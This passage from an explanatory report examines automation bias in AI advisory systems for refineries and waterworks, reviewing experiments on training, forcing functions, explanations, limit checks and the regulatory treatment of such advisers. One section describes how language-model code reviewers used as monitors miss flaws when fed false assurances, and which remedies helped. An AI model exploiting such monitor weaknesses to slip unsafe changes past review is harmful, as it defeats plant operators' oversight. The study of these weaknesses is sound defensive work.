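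In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, students who had seen one false diagnosis early in the session had a catch rate of 95%, against 80% for the others. Skitka's training about both kinds of error raised the catch rate from 36% to 57%. But the training has to include the kind of failure operators need to catch, because practice with missed alarms left AutoCAMS students no better at spotting a false diagnosis.

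Trainees probably also need to find out that the advice was wrong. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online participants check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The first three figures were all wrong for half of the participants and all right for the rest, but the two groups judged the next seven about equally well. Participants who accepted a wrong figure may never have found out, whereas in AutoCAMS a fault persists after the wrong repair, so a student soon learns that the aid has failed.

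A warning costs less than a simulator session, but many of the AutoCAMS students followed the false diagnosis even though they had all received one. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports that warnings did help in three experiments set in a medical context, where they reduced people's tendency to pick up an AI's biases. A plant has little reason not to warn its operators, but it shouldn't expect a warning to replace practice.

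The main drawback of the training is the simulator time it requires. Manzey and colleagues measured the benefit within a single session, so a plant would have to test whether it lasts for months. Seeded tests on the live advisory screen could renew the benefit. These tests make operators more vigilant, which distorts the tests as a measurement but would help here.

### Deciding before the advice appears

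An operator who has already settled on 360°C has something to compare with a recommendation of 364°C. If she sees 364°C first, she may only look for reasons to agree. Asking her to decide first is what psychologists call a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can continue.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps with 199 online participants. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, which they could then revise, only after waiting 30 seconds, or only after clicking a button.

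| When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants | AI's suggestion shown at once | With a forcing step | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| followed the AI | 64% | 48% | not applicable |
| made a different mistake | 27% | 26% | 51% |
| picked the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

The catch rate rose from 36% to 52%. These figures combine the three forcing steps, which did not differ significantly from one another, so they don't show how well deciding first works by itself. People with a forcing step also did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI.

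The forcing steps also made participants less accurate when the AI was right, by about five percentage points. This is inferred from the averages. Participants did better with a forcing step when the AI was wrong, yet over all questions they picked the right ingredient about equally often with one (57%) and without one (56%). The gains and losses roughly cancelled out with an AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. With 20 wrong recommendations in 1,000, the same changes in behaviour would catch about three more errors and lose about 49 sound recommendations. That would be worthwhile only if missing an error did more than about 15 times as much harm as refusing a sound recommendation, which is plausible for a burst furnace tube but not for a slightly higher gas bill.

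Participants also rated the system as more complex when it included a forcing step, and they tended to handle wrong advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A plant that surveyed its operators to choose a design could therefore pick the one with which they catch the fewest errors.

Later results are less favourable. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge defendants from witness testimony, with an AI that contradicted the testimony in the last of three cases. Of those who judged that case before seeing the AI's verdict, 66% reached the conclusion that the testimony supported. After they saw the wrong verdict and could change their answer, 43% were right. Among people who saw the AI's verdict first, 34% were right at the same step, a difference that could be due to chance. The first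 judgments were better because the AI had not yet influenced them, but much of that advantage disappeared after people saw its verdict.

Among participants who had judged first, 86% rejected the wrong verdict, as did 80% of the others. Fewer than half of those who rejected it gave the right answer, and the rest chose a "medium" probability of guilt. An operator could do something similar. If the tube is hot and the temperature should be cut, but the system recommends 364°C, the operator might enter 362°C. The plant would count that as an override, and perhaps as a catch, even though the operator still moved the temperature in the wrong direction.

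Professionals can also abandon a correct judgment when an AI gives them wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI. They gave up an initially correct estimate for wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. They relied on the AI more under time pressure, and those with more experience relied on it less. Because two weeks separated the estimates, the study did not test deciding first, but it suggests that operators should have their own answer in front of them when the advice appears.

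The content of the question also seems to matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people did writing tasks in which an AI proposed a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some had to answer questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some about what would happen if a key step changed, and some about both. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to mental workload. Asking both kinds worked no better than asking about assumptions alone, and may have worked worse. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, though.

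For the furnace, the software could ask the operator to enter "raise", "hold" or "cut" and the reading that concerns her most before showing its recommendation. At 30 seconds each, entries for 200 recommendations would take 100 minutes a month, and the plant could save time by asking only about large changes. The entries would also give the plant the record of her own judgment that it needs to measure how much she relies on the software. Urgent warnings should still appear at once, because a delay while a disturbance is developing could do more harm than asking first would prevent.

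### Explanations that make checking easier

Many products explain their recommendations so that operators can spot faulty reasoning. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this idea in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* using three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so people could not do well just by copying it. Each version of each task had about 100 online participants. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as the words in a review that most influenced its answer.

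Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. For the beer reviews, participants were right 89% of the time with the AI's confidence alone and 88% with an explanation of its answer. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted more of its advice in both cases. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes there were easy to see, which may have taught people to rely on it less.

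The same study also tested giving people the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve. A plant that measured only how often operators accept advice could mistake a drop like this for an improvement.

Explanations can help if they make an error quicker to find. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five online studies with 731 people who had to find the exit from a maze. The AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some versions it also highlighted its route, which passed through a wall when the exit was wrong. Following the highlighted route is much faster than solving a large maze.

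In the first study, with 340 participants, the highlighted route reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in the largest mazes. It made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, perhaps because solving them was not much harder than checking the highlighted route. The format also mattered. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information but did not reduce over-reliance in medium mazes, since people had to trace every step themselves.

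A paragraph about why 364°C improves yield would probably help a furnace operator little, because it could be persuasive and still leave out the hot tube. The equivalent of the highlighted route would be a bar display of each tube's current temperature against its limit, with the temperature the software expects after the change. If a bar crosses its limit, she can see the problem in a second or two. The display takes screen space and some engineering work, and someone has to know beforehand which readings could reveal an error.

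### When refusing takes more work than accepting

The emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues also tested the effect of making it more work to reject a figure. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the others also had to find and enter the right one. Those with the extra work caught fewer errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. They were right slightly more often overall, 68% of the time against 66%, though this difference was no longer clear after Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics.

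The extra work seems to have made people less willing to object without making them any better at recognising errors. If a plant removed a similar burden from its advisory screen, such as a compulsory written reason for each rejection, operators would probably catch more wrong advice but also reject more sound advice. That is worthwhile where wrong advice can burst a tube and a refusal loses only a little yield. Plants could also even out the effort of accepting and rejecting by making risky changes slower to accept, for example by requiring the operator to enter the separate tube thermometer's reading before any increase above a set size.

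Making advice easier to refuse cannot help someone who doesn't recognise the error. Participants caught 82% of figures with a mistyped or invented number and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what to count. For operators, a similar error might be a recommended temperature that is normal for the furnace but wrong for today's crude oil. They need to know the process to catch it, and a better screen can support that knowledge but not replace it.

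Paying people for accuracy had mixed effects. Beck and colleagues offered an extra £0.75 to the most accurate tenth of participants and saw no meaningful improvement, perhaps because the bonus was small and hard to win. In one of the maze studies, with 114 participants, over-reliance fell as the reward for a correct answer rose. Attitudes seemed to matter more than money in the emissions task, where people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. A plant could consider scepticism when choosing who reviews the riskiest recommendations, but participants brought their scepticism to the experiment, which does not show that a plant can instil it.

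### Checking recommendations against operating limits

Software can compare each recommendation with fixed limits before the operator sees it. The furnace's check might cap the temperature and how fast it can change, and reject any increase while a tube is within ten degrees of its own limit. The last rule is the most useful because it can stop a normal-looking recommendation of 364°C when one tube is already too hot.

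Such a check works the same way at any hour, but it stops only the errors that somebody thought to describe. Suppose that 20 of a plant's recommendations are wrong, and that operators catch five of them without the check. Eight of the 20 break a limit, and the check stops all eight. If the operators' five catches are spread evenly over errors that break a limit and errors that don't, operators will still catch three of the 12 that pass the check, and the combined catch rate will rise from 25% to 55%. If four of the five are errors that break a limit, operators will catch only one of the 12, and the combined rate will be 45%.

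In the second case, the operators' own catch rate falls from 25% to 8% because the check has already removed the errors they were best at finding. The operators are no less careful, and the furnace is safer. A plant that introduces limits should therefore report how many wrong recommendations the limits and operators stop together, as well as how many the operators stop.

The drawback is that the check can also block sound recommendations. A limit set for old tubes may be too strict once the plant has replaced them, and operators who see good advice blocked every day may ask engineers to loosen the limit or switch it off. Somebody has to keep the limits up to date and review what they block. Designers should also take care with how the screen reports a pass. A green tick labelled "within limits" means only that the recommendation broke none of the listed rules, but a busy operator could take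 it to mean that the recommendation is safe.

### A second AI as reviewer

A second AI can look for errors that nobody has written a rule for. In Anthropic's study of coding agents, an AI classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the human testers refused. But an AI reviewer can also rely too heavily on its sources. Liu and Gao (2026) found this in *Trusting the Tool* when they had language models look for security flaws in code.

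The models received each piece of code with notes from an analysis program, which listed the risky operations and the safety checks that protected them. Liu and Gao falsified some of these notes, describing either a missing safety check as present (a false assurance) or an existing one as missing (a false alarm). The models could have refuted both kinds by reading the code. The whole study included 16,572 reviews by eleven model configurations from four companies.

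False assurances made the models miss more flawed code. Deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed pieces of code when the notes were true and 64% when they contained false assurances. The largest drop for any model was 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce any model's accuracy. They made deepseek-chat more accurate, because it searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. It disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%.

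When asked to verify the notes one by one, the model refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. It missed false assurances mainly because it didn't check reassuring statements unless something prompted it to. The AutoCAMS students similarly skipped the readings that would have exposed a false diagnosis.

Liu and Gao then tried several remedies:

- **Rewording the assurances as claims to verify.** This raised deepseek-chat's success rate under false assurances by 18 points on the first set of code. On a new set, the gain was much smaller and could have been chance.
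- **Judging the code before seeing the notes.** This is the machine version of deciding first. It helped little against false assurances, with a gain of about five points.
- **Verifying each note in a separate step.** The model first compared every note with the code, then reviewed the code with a list of the notes it had refuted. On 300 new pairs of flawed and corrected code, this raised its success rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been chance.

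The separate step makes the software call the model twice as often, which would matter little for a furnace that gets seven recommendations a day.

These experiments were on code, but the same weakness could appear in a plant. Suppose the advisory system recommends 364°C and adds that all tubes are well below their limits. A reviewer that treats the second statement as background may approve the change without checking the tube temperatures. A safer design would have the reviewer split the advice into separate claims, look up the readings for each one itself, and show the operator any claims the readings contradict. The reviewer would still miss a false claim if it and the advisory system rely on the same faulty sensor.

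The reviewer's approval can also lead the operator to stop checking the advice herself. Suppose she catches 30% of wrong recommendations alone and the reviewer catches 60%. If their misses are independent, together they catch 72%. If she stops checking, the total falls to 60%, which is still twice what she caught alone. The plant could test for this by having the reviewer approve a wrong recommendation in some seeded tests and seeing whether the operator still stops it.

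## How standards, regulators and courts treat advice that is usually followed

A rule can classify an AI adviser by its technical capabilities, such as whether it can send a command to a valve, or by how much it influences people's decisions. Rules based on capabilities are lenient towards an advisory-only system, however often operators follow it, but a high acceptance rate could lead to stricter treatment under rules based on influence.

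This section uses an invented waterworks in the EU as its example, because the EU AI Act's list of critical infrastructure includes water supply but not oil refining. Every hour, an AI system recommends a chlorine dose based on continuous readings of flow, temperature and water quality. It has no write access, so the operator enters each dose herself. Over the past year, operators entered 97% of the recommended doses unchanged. Too little chlorine could let dangerous bacteria reach the public, so a separate instrument sounds an alarm if chlorine in the treated water falls too low.

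### Security agencies' advice to plants

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies is advice rather than law. The agencies distinguish active AI systems, which directly influence control, from more passive ones. They recommend limiting active control without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and because AI may respond too slowly for some processes. They also warn that problems with an active system can escalate before operators notice. For passive systems, they suggest putting recommendations through the plant's existing process for reviewing and approving changes.

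This distinction depends on technical ability, and the waterworks adviser is passive. Putting all its recommendations through change management would be impractical, though, because reviewing 720 hourly doses at ten minutes each would take 120 hours a month. The waterworks could instead use change management to approve a normal range of doses, and require a separate review of any recommendation outside it.

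The agencies do recognise that passive systems can have too much influence. They warn that operators who depend on AI may miss critical safety information when the AI misses it, and may lose the skills to run equipment manually. They recommend training operators to check AI outputs against other sensors or their own senses. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". If such a model recommended the chlorine dose and operators accepted 97% of its recommendations, it would be debatable whether the model or the operators were making the safety decision.

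The agencies recommend performance indicators for the AI, estimates of its false positives and false negatives, and logs of its inputs and outputs, but they do not ask plants to measure how often staff accept or override its recommendations. In their example of a well-monitored system, software with read-only access recommends when to take equipment out of service. The audit trail covers the software's operating data, but the example does not mention recording what staff did with the recommendations. The waterworks could follow this example and still not know that its acceptance rate was 97%.

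### Grading software by its control

The US military's safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, grades software according to how much control it has and how bad the resulting accident could be. It uses control in place of a failure probability because engineers can rarely estimate how often a piece of software will fail. The standard applies to defence systems, but a civilian plant could borrow its categories:

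| Category | What the software does | Work required if an accident could kill someone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no planned way to detect a fault and intervene safely | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information that requires an immediate, predetermined response from the operator | Same as category 1 |
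| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions, with independent backups in both cases | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing |
| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information for operators' decisions, but they don't have to act on it to avoid an accident | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
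| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over safety-related hardware and supplies no safety-related information | None |

The current version is the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), known as Change 1. The Department of the Air Force (2026) uses essentially the same categories in its safety instruction for an engineering test complex. A revision may follow. In *MIL-STD-882E*, a Pentagon presentation, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard.

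The waterworks adviser seems to belong in category 4 when the current dose is safe, because the operator can safely ignore it. If heavy rain washes sewage into the river and she relies on the adviser to learn that the dose must rise, she has to act on its information to prevent harm, which fits category 2 or 3 better. Version 2 of the product, with a button that sends the dose to the controller, would also fall outside category 4, because it issues a command that the operator completes.

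The acceptance rate does not affect this grading, because "influential" describes a kind of software rather than an amount of influence. The adviser would be in category 4 whether operators accepted 97% or 30% of its recommendations. An assessor who knew the rate might argue for a stricter category, but the definitions do not require assessors to check it.

The standard gives less weight to the operator as a safeguard. It ranks procedures and training last among ways to reduce risk, and discourages relying on them alone where an accident could kill or seriously injure someone. The Air Force instruction puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work at between 0.1% and 10%. Engineers who count human action as a major safeguard are not allowed to rate the remaining accident risk below "occasional", which limits the protection-layer credit they can claim. The error rate may exceed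 10% for someone reviewing advice, since 43% of aided students in one AutoCAMS experiment followed a false diagnosis.

International standards bodies have addressed AI more directly. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report covering three uses: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. Within safety functions, it again draws a distinction based on technical ability, separating AI that can make the function's decisions automatically from AI that cannot, for instance because it only supplies diagnoses. A further level covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. The waterworks adviser would probably fit there, because bad doses would make the low-chlorine alarm sound more often.

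The successor series, TS 22440, covers the same three uses, and ISO/IEC is adding material on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. The series was still in development in April 2026, when comments closed on a draft of Part 3, which gives examples.

### Which advisers the EU treats as high-risk

The EU AI Act is binding law, and its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. These include AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property.

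The waterworks adviser's vendor could argue that the product only saves chlorine and that the separate alarm protects the public. A regulator could reply that operators enter 97% of the recommended doses, so a run of bad recommendations would endanger people. The definition doesn't mention the acceptance rate, but the rate is relevant here because bad advice can hardly endanger anyone if operators ignore it.

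Influence enters more openly through an exemption in Article 6(3). A system on the high-risk list escapes the classification if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision-making. The exemption covers four situations:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
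- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A recommended dose that appears before the operator has decided doesn't fit any of these well. The vendor might call it preparatory work, but the operator only has to type in the number. The vendor would have a better case if operators chose the dose first and the software only flagged unusual choices.

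An acceptance rate of 97% suggests material influence but does not prove it. If operators in a shadow-mode trial had chosen the same dose 95% of the time without seeing the recommendation, the advice would have changed few decisions. But the vendor has to assess whether the exemption applies before putting the product on the market. It may have no acceptance data then, so it must judge influence mainly from the product's intended task.

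None of these high-risk obligations applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, a group that includes critical infrastructure, according to FEDIL's summary. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI embedded in products (Leaseurope, *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*).

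Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the amendments mainly postponed them. The law firm Garrigues, in *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, notes that the amendments also change some rules for high-risk systems. The vendor should therefore check the advisory system's classification against the amended text.

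### A duty to make operators aware of automation bias

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard or override the system's output. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely on it automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

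If the waterworks adviser counts as high-risk, its vendor might try to meet the awareness requirement with an on-screen warning and a training module. Operators could understand automation bias and still accept 97% of the recommended doses without checking them. Many AutoCAMS students similarly followed a false diagnosis despite a warning. The ability to override is also a weak test on its own, because operators can have it without ever using it.

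Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the awareness duty falls on the provider, although automation bias occurs where people use the system. Individual, motivational and organisational factors contribute to it, not all of which the provider controls. If the waterworks cut its night shift from two operators to one, the remaining operator would have less time to check each dose, even though the vendor's design hadn't changed. The Act requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence, but the waterworks could meet that requirement with a well-trained operator who has too much to do.

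They also note that the criteria for classing a system as high-risk do not include whether its design encourages automation bias. Two advisory systems with the same intended purpose would be treated alike even if one showed only a dose and an "accept" button and the other first asked the operator for her own estimate.

Enforcement may be difficult too. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that proving automation bias requires knowing the correct outcome, which is hard or impossible to establish for many decisions. Seeded tests would reduce this problem in a plant, and a regulator could ask for their results. Laux and Ruschemeier propose the more modest step of having the technical standards that support the Act refer to the latest research on automation bias.

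### When a credit score becomes the decision

The EU Court of Justice has examined a case in which one company supplied a score and another organisation formally made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused someone a loan, that person asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA outlined how its scoring worked but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that its clients made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

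The case, C-634/21, concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In December 2023 the Court ruled that calculating a person's credit score can itself be such a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with insufficient scores.

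The Court was concerned that treating the score only as preparation for the bank's decision would leave a gap in protection. The applicant might be unable to find out how the score was calculated, because SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it and the bank would not have the information. The fact that a person formally made the final decision therefore did not settle whether the score itself counted as a decision.

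The SCHUFA ruling concerns decisions about people that use their personal data, and it does not govern recommendations for running a plant. A chlorine dose is not such a decision, so Article 22 would not apply to the waterworks adviser even if operators accepted every recommendation.

As an analogy, however, the ruling is the clearest legal example of a test based on influence. An operator who enters 97% of recommended doses would appear to draw strongly on them. But the Court set no percentage, and the evidence before it concerned what happened after an insufficient score, not the overall acceptance rate. The closest equivalent at the waterworks would be how often operators lower the dose when the adviser recommends it. They might do so 99% of the time even if they often refused increases, and too low a dose is the main danger to the public.

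The ruling could matter to a plant that scores its operators, because a log of which operator accepted which recommendation is personal data about that operator. If software turned the log into a reliability score and managers almost always removed people with low scores from the control room, those operators might have an argument under Article 22. A waterworks that measures catch rates to improve its screens and training would face less legal risk than one that uses a score to decide who keeps a job.

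### Whether the user can review the advice

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed a detailed test of whether professionals can judge software's advice for themselves. The agency uses the test to decide whether software that advises doctors and other health professionals counts as a medical device, which it regulates. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains four conditions that Congress set in 2016. Software that meets all four is not a device.

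Under the fourth condition, the software must be intended to let a professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them. The FDA recommends that developers describe the software's method and the data behind it in plain language and report how well the software performed in validation studies. The software should also display the relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. The agency acknowledges that developers may sometimes need to test whether users can carry out such a review.

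The FDA also does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth condition, because the user is unlikely to have time for an independent review. Part of its reasoning is automation bias, which it warns increases when people must act urgently. For example, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems, but it would regulate the same software if it predicted an event within 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still has not defined "time-critical".

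The FDA's rules do not apply to a waterworks, but its test is easy to apply to one. The operator has up to an hour to consider each dose, which should be enough for a review. To meet the fourth condition, the screen would have to show her the readings behind the recommendation, any sensor that had stopped reporting, and the water conditions in which engineers had validated the software. A recommendation of 1.4 milligrams per litre without that information would fail. Advice during a sudden contamination incident would also fail if she had only a minute or two to respond.

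Even with an excellent screen, the adviser would probably fail two of the other conditions:

- **The type of data.** Software that analyses a pattern or signal from a measuring system remains a device. The FDA treats a single blood glucose result as ordinary medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern. The waterworks adviser uses continuous readings.
- **The form of the advice.** The software must support the professional's judgement without giving a specific directive. A ranked list of treatment options can qualify, and the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The adviser gives a single dose when several might be reasonable.

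If a medical product failed, the FDA could require evidence of its safety and effectiveness, even though a doctor made every final decision. Failing would not ban the product. A water regulator that took the same approach could require an advisory vendor to prove that its recommendations are good, instead of relying on the operator to catch the bad ones.

The 97% acceptance rate would not determine whether the software meets the FDA's test. The fourth condition is whether the software is intended to make independent review possible, so a well-designed screen could satisfy it even if operators never looked at the supporting readings. The waterworks would need seeded tests to find out whether operators looked at them.
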